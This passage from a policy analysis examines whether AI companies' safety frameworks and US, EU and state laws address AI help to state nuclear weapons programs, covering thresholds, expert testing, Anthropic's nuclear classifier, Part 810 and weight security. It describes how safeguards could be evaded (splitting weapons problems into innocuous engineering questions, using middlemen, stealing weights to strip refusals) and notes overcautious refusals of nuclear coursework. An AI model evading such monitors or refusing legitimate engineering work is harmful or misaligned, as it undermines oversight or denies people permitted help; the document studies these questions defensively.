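| Severe | Thousands dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Yes | Yes, if the state uses the weapon |
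| Net new | Not achievable by that actor, or at that scale or cost, with tools from about 2021 | Yes | Only if the state would otherwise fail or pay much more |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Immediate harm, or harm that nobody can feasibly prevent afterward | Yes | Not before the weapon is used |

The last two criteria fit state programs badly, because they work better for a single attack than for the slow spread of nuclear weapons to more governments. If AI helps a state get the bomb two years sooner than it otherwise would have, the harm may not count as net new, even if other governments needed those two years to stop it. A new arsenal is also not an immediate harm, and it is not quite irremediable, since South Africa dismantled its own.

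OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological risks to its research categories, a list of dangers that do not meet its criteria but deserve more study. It did not specify which criteria these risks failed to meet. It explained that making a working weapon requires considerable expertise and information, much of it classified, and faces major physical barriers such as access to fissile material and specialized equipment. It added that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting.

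The point about physical barriers is convincing for terrorists but proves little about a state such as Japan, which already has plenty of fissile material. Classification limits what a public model can have learned, though Livermore's young physicists made considerable progress on a bomb design without secret data. It also makes the danger difficult to test, but that difficulty doesn't show whether the danger is large or small. OpenAI seems to accept this, since it promised to prioritize nuclear risks over radiological ones because they are more severe.

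OpenAI's definition of the research category fits state programs surprisingly well. It covers models that could enable someone to develop or obtain a nuclear weapon, or significantly speed this up, while escaping detection. It therefore includes all three ways AI could help a state, which are success, speed and secrecy. The troubleshooting model would meet the definition if the state's program was secret. It might not if everyone knew about the program, as with a state that is sprinting for a bomb or has a great power's protection.

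However, OpenAI's research category has few definite consequences for nuclear capability. If a model has high biological capability, OpenAI's framework forbids releasing it without sufficient safeguards. For nuclear capability, OpenAI plans to strengthen safeguards and consider further steps in consultation with the US government, but no threshold triggers this. OpenAI's models must still refuse high-risk questions about building weapons, and the company tests whether they do. But under the research category, OpenAI never has to decide that refusals are not enough.

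### OpenAI's legal framework and the changes since August

In May 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how it complies with the new laws (OpenAI, 2026). The framework lists CBRN attacks and accidents among the risks it manages and repeats the 2025 explanation about classified knowledge and physical barriers almost word for word. It divides CBRN capability into three tiers.

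None of the examples given for the tiers is nuclear. Tier 1 covers models that give little advantage over search engines, or that give minor uplift or lower barriers for experts. Tier 2 covers models that help novices create known biological or chemical threats. Tier 3 covers models that enable an expert to develop a new threat comparable to a new and very deadly disease agent, or that can make a biological threat from start to finish without human help.

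The examples for Tier 1, the least worrying, include a model that troubleshoots common failures without being asked and one that gives step-by-step guidance with specific parameters. Such help may not be enough for a beginner in biology to make a weapon, but it could be some of the most useful help a model can give a state with many half-working machines. The troubleshooting model would probably be in Tier 1 unless OpenAI made a separate judgment about nuclear risk, which the framework allows but does not describe.

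OpenAI has been revising its Preparedness Framework since August. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the revision followed a cybersecurity incident and came after the company's Astra model neared the "critical" threshold for cyber capability. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra had become the first OpenAI model to reach that threshold and therefore needed stronger safeguards. OpenAI could make this designation because its framework had a threshold for cyber capability, but there is no equivalent for nuclear weapons.

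Later in September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* set out early guidelines for documenting the safety of training runs, which the company was still working to formalize in a framework. Its November overview, *Managing frontier AI risk*, mainly covers aligning models, confining them to secure environments, blocking misuse and monitoring. The rewrite could still change the nuclear category, but the incidents that prompted it were unrelated to nuclear weapons.

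### Four other companies

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies with such policies, including Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI. The 2025 versions differ in whether they cover nuclear weapons. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework includes them in a CBRN threshold for help to actors with low to medium resources. Depending on what counts as medium, this might include a poor state, but is very unlikely to include Iran or Japan. Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework also covers all four kinds of CBRN weapon, and refers generally to an actor who wants to develop and use one.

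Meta's Frontier AI Framework covers cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, but not nuclear ones. xAI says its Grok models should not help anyone build weapons of mass destruction, including nuclear weapons, but the tests it describes are mostly about biology and chemistry. Which rule applies to a nuclear program, if any, could therefore depend on the model it uses.

### What the companies have tested

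OpenAI published some tests of nuclear capability before it changed the category. The December 2024 system card for its o1 model, the safety document released with the model, describes written questions about nuclear and radiological subjects. OpenAI found that o1 could not meaningfully help anyone develop such weapons, but said it could not assess some steps because it had used no classified information. It said a full assessment would require working with the US Department of Energy.

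Anthropic left the testing of its models for dangerous nuclear capability to the National Nuclear Security Administration. According to the Claude Opus 4 system card from May 2025, the company gets only high-level results and guidance. Anthropic says these evaluations cover proliferation risk, a term that normally includes states.

The government's tests are probably better, because officials can compare a model's answers with real weapons knowledge. OpenAI's were easier for outsiders to judge, but a written exam doesn't measure whether a model would save a team of engineers any time. Neither company has published a test in which experienced people work on a realistic engineering problem with and without a model, so no public measurement could trigger a state-program threshold. The Frontier Model Forum's nuclear work doesn't fill this gap, because it concerned theft and sabotage.

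### What the laws cover

Williams and Freund note that company policies became a foundation for AI laws in California, New York and the European Union. The laws kept the CBRN category, including nuclear weapons, even as Anthropic and OpenAI began to treat nuclear weapons differently.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, better known as SB 53, requires large AI developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. The definition covers only incidents in which the model does one of several things, such as providing expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.

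The definition specifies the level of help but not who receives it, so help to a foreign government can count. The level of help is a poor measure of uplift, because expert-level advice may add nothing in a laboratory full of experts. The requirement of a material contribution partly corrects for this. The law excludes information that is publicly available in much the same form elsewhere, and lawful activities of the US government. An American weapons laboratory could therefore use a model for work that might count as a catastrophic risk in another country's laboratory.

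The definition applies less clearly to a weapon that a state builds and stores, since nobody has been hurt. In the earlier invented example, AI raised a state's chance of having a weapon by 6 percentage points, but the chance of a nuclear attack by only about 1 in 800. A 1 in 800 chance of a destroyed city seems material, but companies could reasonably disagree about whether it is foreseeable.

New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature first passed it in June 2025, covered the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon if this killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or caused at least $1 billion in damage. The governor signed it in December 2025 after agreeing on changes to bring it closer to California's law.

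The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI gives companies a way to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a model document for companies, restates the Code's definitions. Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risk is one of four risks that companies must always assess. It covers attacks and accidents that AI makes more likely by significantly lowering barriers for malicious actors, or more harmful by significantly increasing what they can achieve. The wording about barriers seems aimed mostly at novices, but an expert team could fall under the definition if AI increased the harm it could do. However, a government that builds a bomb as a deterrent has not carried out an attack, and it may not be a malicious actor in the sense the Code intended.

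The EU code requires companies to define risk tiers, with at least one beyond what their models can currently do, but lets them decide what the tiers contain. Because CBRN counts as a single risk, a company can define tiers for biology and chemistry and have no nuclear tier at all, as OpenAI has done. SB 53 also leaves the details to the developer. The laws therefore require companies to address nuclear risk, but they do not require anyone to decide how much help to a state would be too much.

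The table lists the rules by developer, followed by the laws.

| Document | Date | Nuclear weapons included? | Recipient of the help | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, policy 2.2 | May 2025 | Yes | Novices; moderately resourced state programs | More people could do serious damage (novice threshold) |
| Anthropic, policy 3.4 | July 2026 | Not in the weapons thresholds; "weapons development" appears under automated research | Novices and expert teams; top-tier states under automated research | None for dropping nuclear weapons |
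| Anthropic, compliance framework | In use since January 2026 | Yes | None named in the announcement | Legal requirements |
| OpenAI, first framework | December 2023 | Yes | Novices above experts, unless the threat is new | Wider access is more dangerous |
| OpenAI, version 2 | April 2025 | Research category only | Anyone who escapes detection | Classified knowledge, physical barriers |
| OpenAI, legal framework | May 2026 | Yes, but no nuclear tier | Novices and experts, with biological and chemical examples | Same as in 2025 |
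| Google DeepMind | 2025 | Yes | Actors with low to medium resources | None specific to nuclear weapons |
| Microsoft | 2025 | Yes | An actor seeking a weapon | None specific to nuclear weapons |
| xAI | 2025 | Yes, but tests are mostly biological and chemical | Malicious users | Preventing mass violence |
| Meta | 2025 | No | Users seeking chemical or biological weapons | Limited to risks that meet set criteria |
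| California, SB 53 | In force January 2026 | Yes | None named | Harm to more than 50 people or $1 billion in damage |
| New York, RAISE Act | Signed December 2025 | Yes | None named | Similar large-scale harm |
| EU Code of Practice | 2025 | Yes | Malicious actors | Large-scale harm to the public |

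## What designation should require if states are the recipients

Anyone writing a rule about nuclear help from AI has four options: no nuclear designation, a novice threshold, a state-program threshold, or a decision by a government agency with access to secrets. The hypothetical troubleshooting model is a good case for comparing them because it can't help a beginner but takes two years off a state's ten-year program.

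### Four ways to decide

OpenAI has come closest to having no nuclear designation, citing physical barriers and classified knowledge. A better argument for having none is that security against theft protects the whole model, so a company that has already strengthened its security because of biological weapons has protected nuclear knowledge to the same degree. A nuclear designation would then add little except filters for nuclear subjects, which a company can add without a designation.

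This argument fails if the risk of helping a state calls for stronger safeguards than the risk of helping a biological terrorist. It probably does, because states are better at stealing models. A company without a nuclear threshold also never has to determine whether a model has reached one. OpenAI says it has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule out that the model had done so. If OpenAI applied the same caution to nuclear weapons, being unable to test a model would be a reason to designate that model.

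A novice threshold is the easiest to test, and it covers the unlikely case of a group that has material and then gets stuck. But it is hard to decide what the test should assume about the material. If the novice still has to get it, the threshold has the same flaw as Anthropic's old CBRN-3, and a model will hardly ever reach it. If he already has it, a model might cross the threshold by explaining physics that was in libraries in 1977 and that every state program's scientists know. The troubleshooting model would not cross the threshold under either assumption.

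A state-program threshold would cover that model, and it would make the company consider how governments might use or steal it. The best argument against the threshold is that it measures an ordinary skill. Diagnosing why a machine keeps failing is much the same work in a weapons program as in a brewery, so every good engineering model might eventually cross the threshold. The company would then have to defend its main product against governments permanently, and it would be tempted to reinterpret the rule instead.

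A government can base designation on information no company has, such as what a particular foreign program is stuck on, and apply the same decision to every developer in its territory. The United States already has a similar procedure for cyber capability. A June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, directs several agencies to create a classified benchmark. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, then decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers take part voluntarily, and by its own terms the order does not authorize mandatory licensing. The NNSA could do the same job for nuclear capability.

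The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would put an evaluation program in the Department of Energy, which includes the NNSA. It would also bar companies from deploying an advanced model until the model met the program's criteria, according to Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025).

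The main drawback of a government decision is that outsiders can't check it. DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*, reported in August that the NSA's deputy director did not say which companies were taking part. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, pointed out that the administration had still not published its framework in October, so outsiders did not know which models it covered or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with other governments. A government also has its own interests, and the United States might be as relaxed about an ally that used an American model as it once was about Pakistan's program.

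A state-program threshold and a government decision would probably work better together than separately. The company could publicly commit to a threshold and the safeguards that follow from it, and the government could do the measuring.

### A test with experts

The table compares a typical novice test with what a state-program threshold would need.

| | Novice test | State-program test |
|---|---|---|
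| Participants | People with basic training | Teams of experienced engineers and scientists |
| Task | Questions or a known procedure, for hours or weeks | Making an unfamiliar process run reliably, for months |
| Comparison group | Novices with the internet | Equally good teams with libraries and ordinary engineering software |
| Main measure | Share who succeed | Time saved |
| Judges | Specialists with a marking scheme | Weapons experts with security clearances |

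Time is the better measure for experts because most competent teams will succeed in the end. But completion times vary widely between teams, so a small saving is hard to detect. Suppose two-thirds of teams finish within a factor of about 1.65 of the typical time. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 20 percent saving, researchers would need about 80 teams with the model and 80 without. To detect a 50 percent saving, they would need only about ten of each.

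A halving is also roughly the right effect to look for, because the ten-year program in the earlier example needed a halving to save two years. Researchers could use fewer teams if each one fixed many separate faults, half of them with the model's help, because differences between teams would then mostly cancel out.

The comparison also needs a fixed starting point. OpenAI compares its models with the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) suggests the best models of 2023 as a baseline for expert teams working on chemical and biological weapons. If testers compared each model only with the one before it, ten models in a row could each cut the time a team needs by 7 percent, and nobody would notice that the total reduction had passed half.

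Universities or independent evaluators could run part of the test openly, using a harmless industrial process. That would show whether a model speeds up troubleshooting in general, but it would reveal little about problems specific to weapons. To test those, people with clearances would have to ask the model realistic questions and judge whether the answers were right and how much time they would have saved. Someone who has long known an answer can't easily estimate how long a newcomer would need to find it. Intelligence about where past programs got stuck, and for how long, would help with that estimate.

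A company can't do this part alone. Chan Robles' *10 C.F.R. Part 810*, an older text of a US federal regulation, defines "Restricted Data" as all data about the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons that the government has not declassified. A company that collected its model's best answers on weapon design and had an expert mark the correct ones might therefore be producing secret data on its own computers. It would also be grading its own product, and it would save money if the product failed to reach the threshold.

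The government needs the company as well, because the company's engineers know best how to get good work out of the model. OpenAI treats a single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do.

Some of the framework for joint testing already exists. A 2024 national security memorandum, quoted in *Linkpost memorandum on advancing the United States*, called for classified and unclassified tests of whether AI models create or worsen nuclear and radiological risks. It also called for both automated tests and human testers, and for a secure way to transfer companies' models to government facilities.

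In May 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department office, signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the agreements support work in classified settings, and developers frequently supply models with safeguards reduced or removed. By then, the office had completed more than 40 evaluations. The announcement refers to national security in general but does not mention nuclear weapons or trials with expert teams.

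### What the nuclear classifier would catch

The value of a designation also depends on whether the safeguards it calls for would hinder a state. The most familiar safeguards are refusals and classifiers. A classifier is a separate AI system that reads conversations and labels them, much as a spam filter labels email.

Anthropic developed its nuclear classifier with the NNSA and the national laboratories. After NNSA staff spent a year testing Claude in a secure environment, the agency gave the company a list of signs that distinguish worrying conversations about weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier and tested it on hundreds of invented prompts. The classifier detected 94.8 percent of the weapons queries and flagged none of the harmless ones, and 96.2 percent of its labels were correct. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot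 dangerous nuclear chats* noted that it labeled the other 5.2 percent of weapons queries as benign.

These figures imply that about 73 percent of the test prompts were about weapons, while in real use almost every conversation is harmless. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* puts the number of prompts at more than 300. If there were 300, about 80 were harmless. A classifier that wrongly flags 3 percent of harmless conversations would have about a 9 percent chance of flagging none of those 80, so the perfect score is weaker evidence than it looks.

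In real use, the classifier raised false alarms when events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, flagging people who were only discussing the news. A further step, which summarizes several flagged conversations together, correctly identified those conversations as harmless. Anthropic also reports that the classifier caught the company's own testers, who did not know it was running. The classifier was still experimental then and monitored only a percentage of Claude's traffic.

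All of this concerns people who ask about nuclear weapons, but a state's engineers would seldom need to ask about them. They would ask questions that a dairy might also ask, such as why a pump keeps losing pressure, why two measurements disagree, or where the bug is in a piece of software. Such a conversation would presumably show few of the NNSA's signs, because it wouldn't mention anything nuclear. Summarizing many conversations together might reveal more, but only if the company could tell that they were related.

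Refusals and classifiers still have some value against states. To get around them, a program has to break a weapons problem into ordinary engineering questions, which takes someone who already understands the problem. Strong programs have such people, but weak ones would more often have to ask directly, and the model would refuse or the classifier would flag the conversation.

### Checking the customer

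When a question looks harmless, a developer can still try to find out who is asking. Anthropic's policy already exempts trusted users from some of its filters on chemical and biological subjects. A similar arrangement for nuclear subjects would let a reactor company or a university prove its identity and work normally, while anonymous users got a more cautious model.

American developers generally do not offer their models in Iran or North Korea. A state program could still get access through a company or a student abroad, just as Pakistan, Iraq and Libya got equipment through foreign firms and middlemen, and sending questions through a middleman is much easier than shipping centrifuges.

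Sellers of AI chips already have to make stricter checks. Under a January 2026 US rule on exports to China and Macau, the exporter must confirm that no banned user will get access to the chips, even remotely or after the sale. The importer must also vet its own customers, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026). An AI company with hundreds of millions of users could not vet them all this way, but it could vet the few who want detailed help with enrichment.

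Several of the most capable latent states are American allies, and blocking whole countries does not address the risk from allies. For them, the United States would need a rule based on the kind of help as well as the country. It has had such a rule for nuclear advice since long before AI models existed.

### Nuclear advice under US law

The regulation, Part 810 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, covers people and companies under US jurisdiction who directly or indirectly help to produce plutonium or enriched uranium abroad. It can also apply to advice given to foreigners inside the United States. Its definition of assistance, reproduced by CustomsMobile, includes instruction, skills, training, working knowledge and consulting, which is close to a list of the ways people pass on tacit knowledge.

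Part 810 may or may not cover an AI model's answer. The rule exempts public information, and a model learns mostly from public text. However, the Department of Energy's *Part 810 Frequently Asked Questions* warns that an analysis of public information may fall under the rule if the analysis itself is not public. A model produces such an analysis when it reads a team's test reports and uses published engineering to explain why the team's machines are failing.

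A human consultant who did that for a foreign enrichment plant would need specific permission from the Secretary of Energy, even if the plant were in France or Japan. A company whose model answers a stranger automatically may not have provided assistance in the same sense. The department could reduce this uncertainty by issuing an advisory opinion, and it normally answers requests for one within 30 days.

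Part 810 is a useful model because its rules vary by activity. After adding Thailand, the Department of Energy (2026) announced that American companies can export ordinary reactor technology to 51 destinations without advance approval. These destinations have a nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States and raise no other policy or security concerns, according to Morgan Lewis' *DOE Adds Thailand to Part 810 Generally Authorized Destination List* (2026). Exporting enrichment or reprocessing technology requires specific permission for every destination. An AI developer could likewise answer reactor questions freely from those 51 destinations and require every customer to prove its identity before getting detailed help with enrichment or reprocessing.

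The regulation concerns the production of nuclear material, so it would not cover everything a weapons program might ask about. Weapon design falls mostly under secrecy law. The regulation also excludes technology that is not specific to nuclear plants, such as diesel generators, so it would probably not cover the questions about pumps and software.

### Protecting the weights

A state that steals a model's weights (its trained parameters) can run the model on its own computers and remove its refusals. The developer's classifiers and customer checks would no longer apply.

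The usual yardstick for protection against theft is a 2024 report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues for the research institute RAND. They considered attackers ranging from opportunistic criminals to well-funded state operations and identified 38 distinct methods of attack, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, whose head co-wrote the report. They also defined five security levels. Level 1 stops amateurs, Level 3 stops more capable criminal groups or insiders, and Level 5 is for a developer that a major state has made a top-priority target. In *Security*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, the speaker guessed that most leading companies were somewhere between Levels 2 and 3, and that the most advanced might be starting on Level 4.

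Anthropic recommends security roughly at Level 4 for models that could replace scarce experts in chemical and biological weapons. In 2025 it did not require its ASL-3 security standard to stop sophisticated insiders or employees working for a foreign state. It reasoned that the danger from novices came from large numbers of people getting around the model's filters, and that few employees could steal the weights. This exclusion is reasonable for a novice threshold but would be a serious omission for a state-program threshold, because a government needs to steal the model only once.

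A company can't reach Level 5 alone. According to *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), Level 5 has to withstand states whose expertise is years ahead of anything publicly known. A company can't test its defenses against methods it has never heard of, but a government can at least test them against its own methods. The standard's first version contains 43 controls and concentrates on buildings, hardware and staff, because companies have to plan these years ahead. Its target date is 2028 or 2029.

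Cost is another obstacle. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimates that Level 5 could take five years of research and a massive investment that companies have too little incentive to make. It argues that governments will probably have to help, and Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort.

But a developer may not need Level 5 to keep its model away from a new nuclear program. The states with the best hackers, such as the United States, Russia and China, already have nuclear weapons, and so does North Korea. A developer that had actually reached Level 4 could probably keep its weights from most states that might still want a first bomb. A nuclear power could still steal the model and give it to one of those states, and US officials say China has already given Pakistan a bomb design.

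A state can also learn how to build a similar model. In a later report, RAND notes that the techniques behind AI progress are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories, which makes them far harder to contain than weights.

### Models that no single developer controls

A state doesn't need to steal an open-weight model, because anyone can download it. The developer can't block users, monitor their questions or take the model back, so designation would have to come before release. The developer of a closed model can at least add a filter later.

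A United States rule of January 2025 would have restricted exports of certain model weights, but the government announced four months later that it would not enforce it. A rule of November 2026 formally abolished the export category for model weights, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. The same rule tightened access to chips.

The November rule is about renting advanced chips that a country may not buy. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) says the rule is meant to stop customers from getting around export restrictions by using data centers in third countries. BIS had held since 2009 that providing computing power over the internet was not an export. Exporters now need a license if they know their chips will go to a data center that provides a large amount of computing power to companies based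 in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China or Iran.

A large amount means more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. That is far too few to train a leading model, so the rule could slow a country that wants to build its own. But one or two eight-chip servers can run even a large open-weight model, and a few more could probably serve all the engineers in a weapons program.

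The rule also does little about access to American AI models over the internet. BIS has traditionally not treated a foreigner's use of software on an American server as an export, as long as the user can't download the software and receives no controlled technology. The new rule narrows that position but doesn't abandon it, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

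### If states can go around it

Designation is pointless against the strongest states, which can use an open-weight model, steal a closed one or train their own. A government that has its own leading AI model loses nothing when an American company refuses to help.

For other states, going around the safeguards takes time. Suppose a program has problems that would take four years to solve without help, or two years with a model. If the program has to wait a year for an equally good open-weight model, it solves a year's worth of problems without help and the remaining three years' worth in a year and a half. The work takes two and a half years in total, so designation has delayed the program by six months. With the same 10 percent yearly risk of an early end as in the earlier example, the program's chance of lasting long enough falls from about 43 to 41 percent.

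A six-month delay is modest, and a program that started after the open-weight model appeared would not be delayed even that long. But six months can matter to governments that are negotiating or deciding whether to attack, and the safeguards might require very little extra from a developer that already needs most of them because of the risk from biological weapons.

Weak programs have fewer alternatives to safeguarded models than strong ones do, because they may lack chips, hackers or staff who can adapt a downloaded model. Safeguards therefore constrain them most, but they can also do the least with AI's help. Designation would help most against a state in between, such as Iran, which has capable engineers but no leading model of its own.

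A designation could also be useful even if it blocked nobody. If a classified test showed that a model halved the time experts spent on weaponization problems, intelligence agencies would have to shorten their estimates of how long a state needs to build a bomb. Anthropic already plans to give policymakers a similar warning about novel chemical and biological weapons. When a model reaches that threshold, the company intends to identify the most worrying routes to a weapon and recommend ways to detect them early. A nuclear threshold could require the same, and the warning would apply even if the state used another developer's model.

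The harm to civilian nuclear engineering is a more serious objection to broad limits. Anthropic acknowledges that an overcautious model might refuse to help with nuclear engineering coursework. If limits took one hour a week from each of 100,000 civilian engineers, the industry would lose the equivalent of 2,500 full-time engineers. The limits could also make reactors less safe by delaying a repair. Part 810 takes this danger into account. eCFR's *§ 810.6 Generally authorized activities* lets Americans help a foreign plant under IAEA safeguards deal with a radiological emergency if they notify the Department of Energy and it does not object within 48 hours.

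Limits on enrichment, reprocessing and weapon design would not affect most of these engineers. Few companies enrich uranium or reprocess fuel commercially, so a developer could reasonably check each one. But such narrow limits would leave help with general troubleshooting open to everyone, which may be what a competent state program wants most.
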